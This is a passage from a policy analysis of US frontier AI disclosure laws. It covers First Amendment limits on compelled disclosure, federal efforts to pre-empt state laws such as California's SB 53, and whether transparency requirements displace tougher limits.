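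The free-speech objection depends on what a law makes companies write. Since the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer*, American courts have generally let governments require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services, provided the duty isn't too burdensome. The Dodd-Frank Act's mine-safety rule fits this description because it requires counts of citations and injuries. A rule under another part of the act required companies to describe certain products as not "found to be" free of minerals that finance war in central Africa, but a federal appeals court struck down that requirement. In 2024 another appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

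A duty to publish the results of a hacking test is therefore likely to be easier to defend in court than a duty to explain whether a chatbot is politically fair. Lawmakers who want disclosure about elections could reduce the legal risk by asking for facts, such as how many influence operations a company removed or the date of each change to its chatbot's instructions on political questions. Confidential reports to a regulator should also be easier to defend, since they don't make a company address the public.

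### State laws and federal pre-emption

As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides the states' frontier AI laws. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funds (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a national standard under which states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026). In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules and are therefore void.

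Congress has considered replacing state disclosure duties with federal ones. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have imposed a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI. In return, large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and undergo independent audits every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). At the December panel, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, called three years "a lifetime in AI" when he objected to a three-year freeze in the proposed federal law.

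The two representatives' later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. If "new" means later than the federal law, SB 53 might survive, but California could no longer add its 48-hour deadline. On 19 November Trahan described a revised version that would set a minimum and let stricter state laws stand. Obernolte hasn't endorsed the changes, and Trahan may proceed without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That falls short of the 60 votes needed to end debate on most Senate bills and the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto.

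The choice between a national minimum and a national maximum is especially important for elections. The June draft used almost the same definition of catastrophic risk as the states, so it too would have left out election harm. Under a national minimum, a state could still require developers to disclose more about influence operations, but a national maximum might forbid that.

The California, New York and Illinois laws use nearly the same text, and a developer that meets the shortest reporting deadline meets the others too. Schruers' example of a real conflict comes from child-safety laws, some of which require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. Still, supporters of a single national standard are right that fifty different laws would be wasteful. California accepted a version of this argument in SB 53, which overrides city and county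 rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### Whether transparency displaces limits

The history of SB 53 partly supports critics who warn of "transparency washing". CalMatters describes the act as a compromise after Newsom's veto of an earlier bill, one that replaced regulatory control with transparency. The 2025 act requires safety frameworks and incident reports, but not the audits and shutdown capability that the earlier bill would have required.

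Singer and colleagues defend SB 53 in a Carnegie Endowment report as a first step that "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". Within 14 months of signing it, Newsom was promoting several of the measures he had once rejected, which makes it hard to argue that disclosure laws permanently block tougher ones. But this doesn't prove that SB 53 caused him to change his position, since he was responding to attacks that the public had mostly learned about in other ways.

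Limits also depend on disclosure. California could not order a dangerous model stopped without knowing about the danger, and often only the developer will know. But developers who expect a report to lead to a shutdown will have a stronger reason to decide that an incident doesn't meet the reporting threshold. An emergency power would therefore need a clear definition of what companies must report and auditors who can examine unreported incidents.
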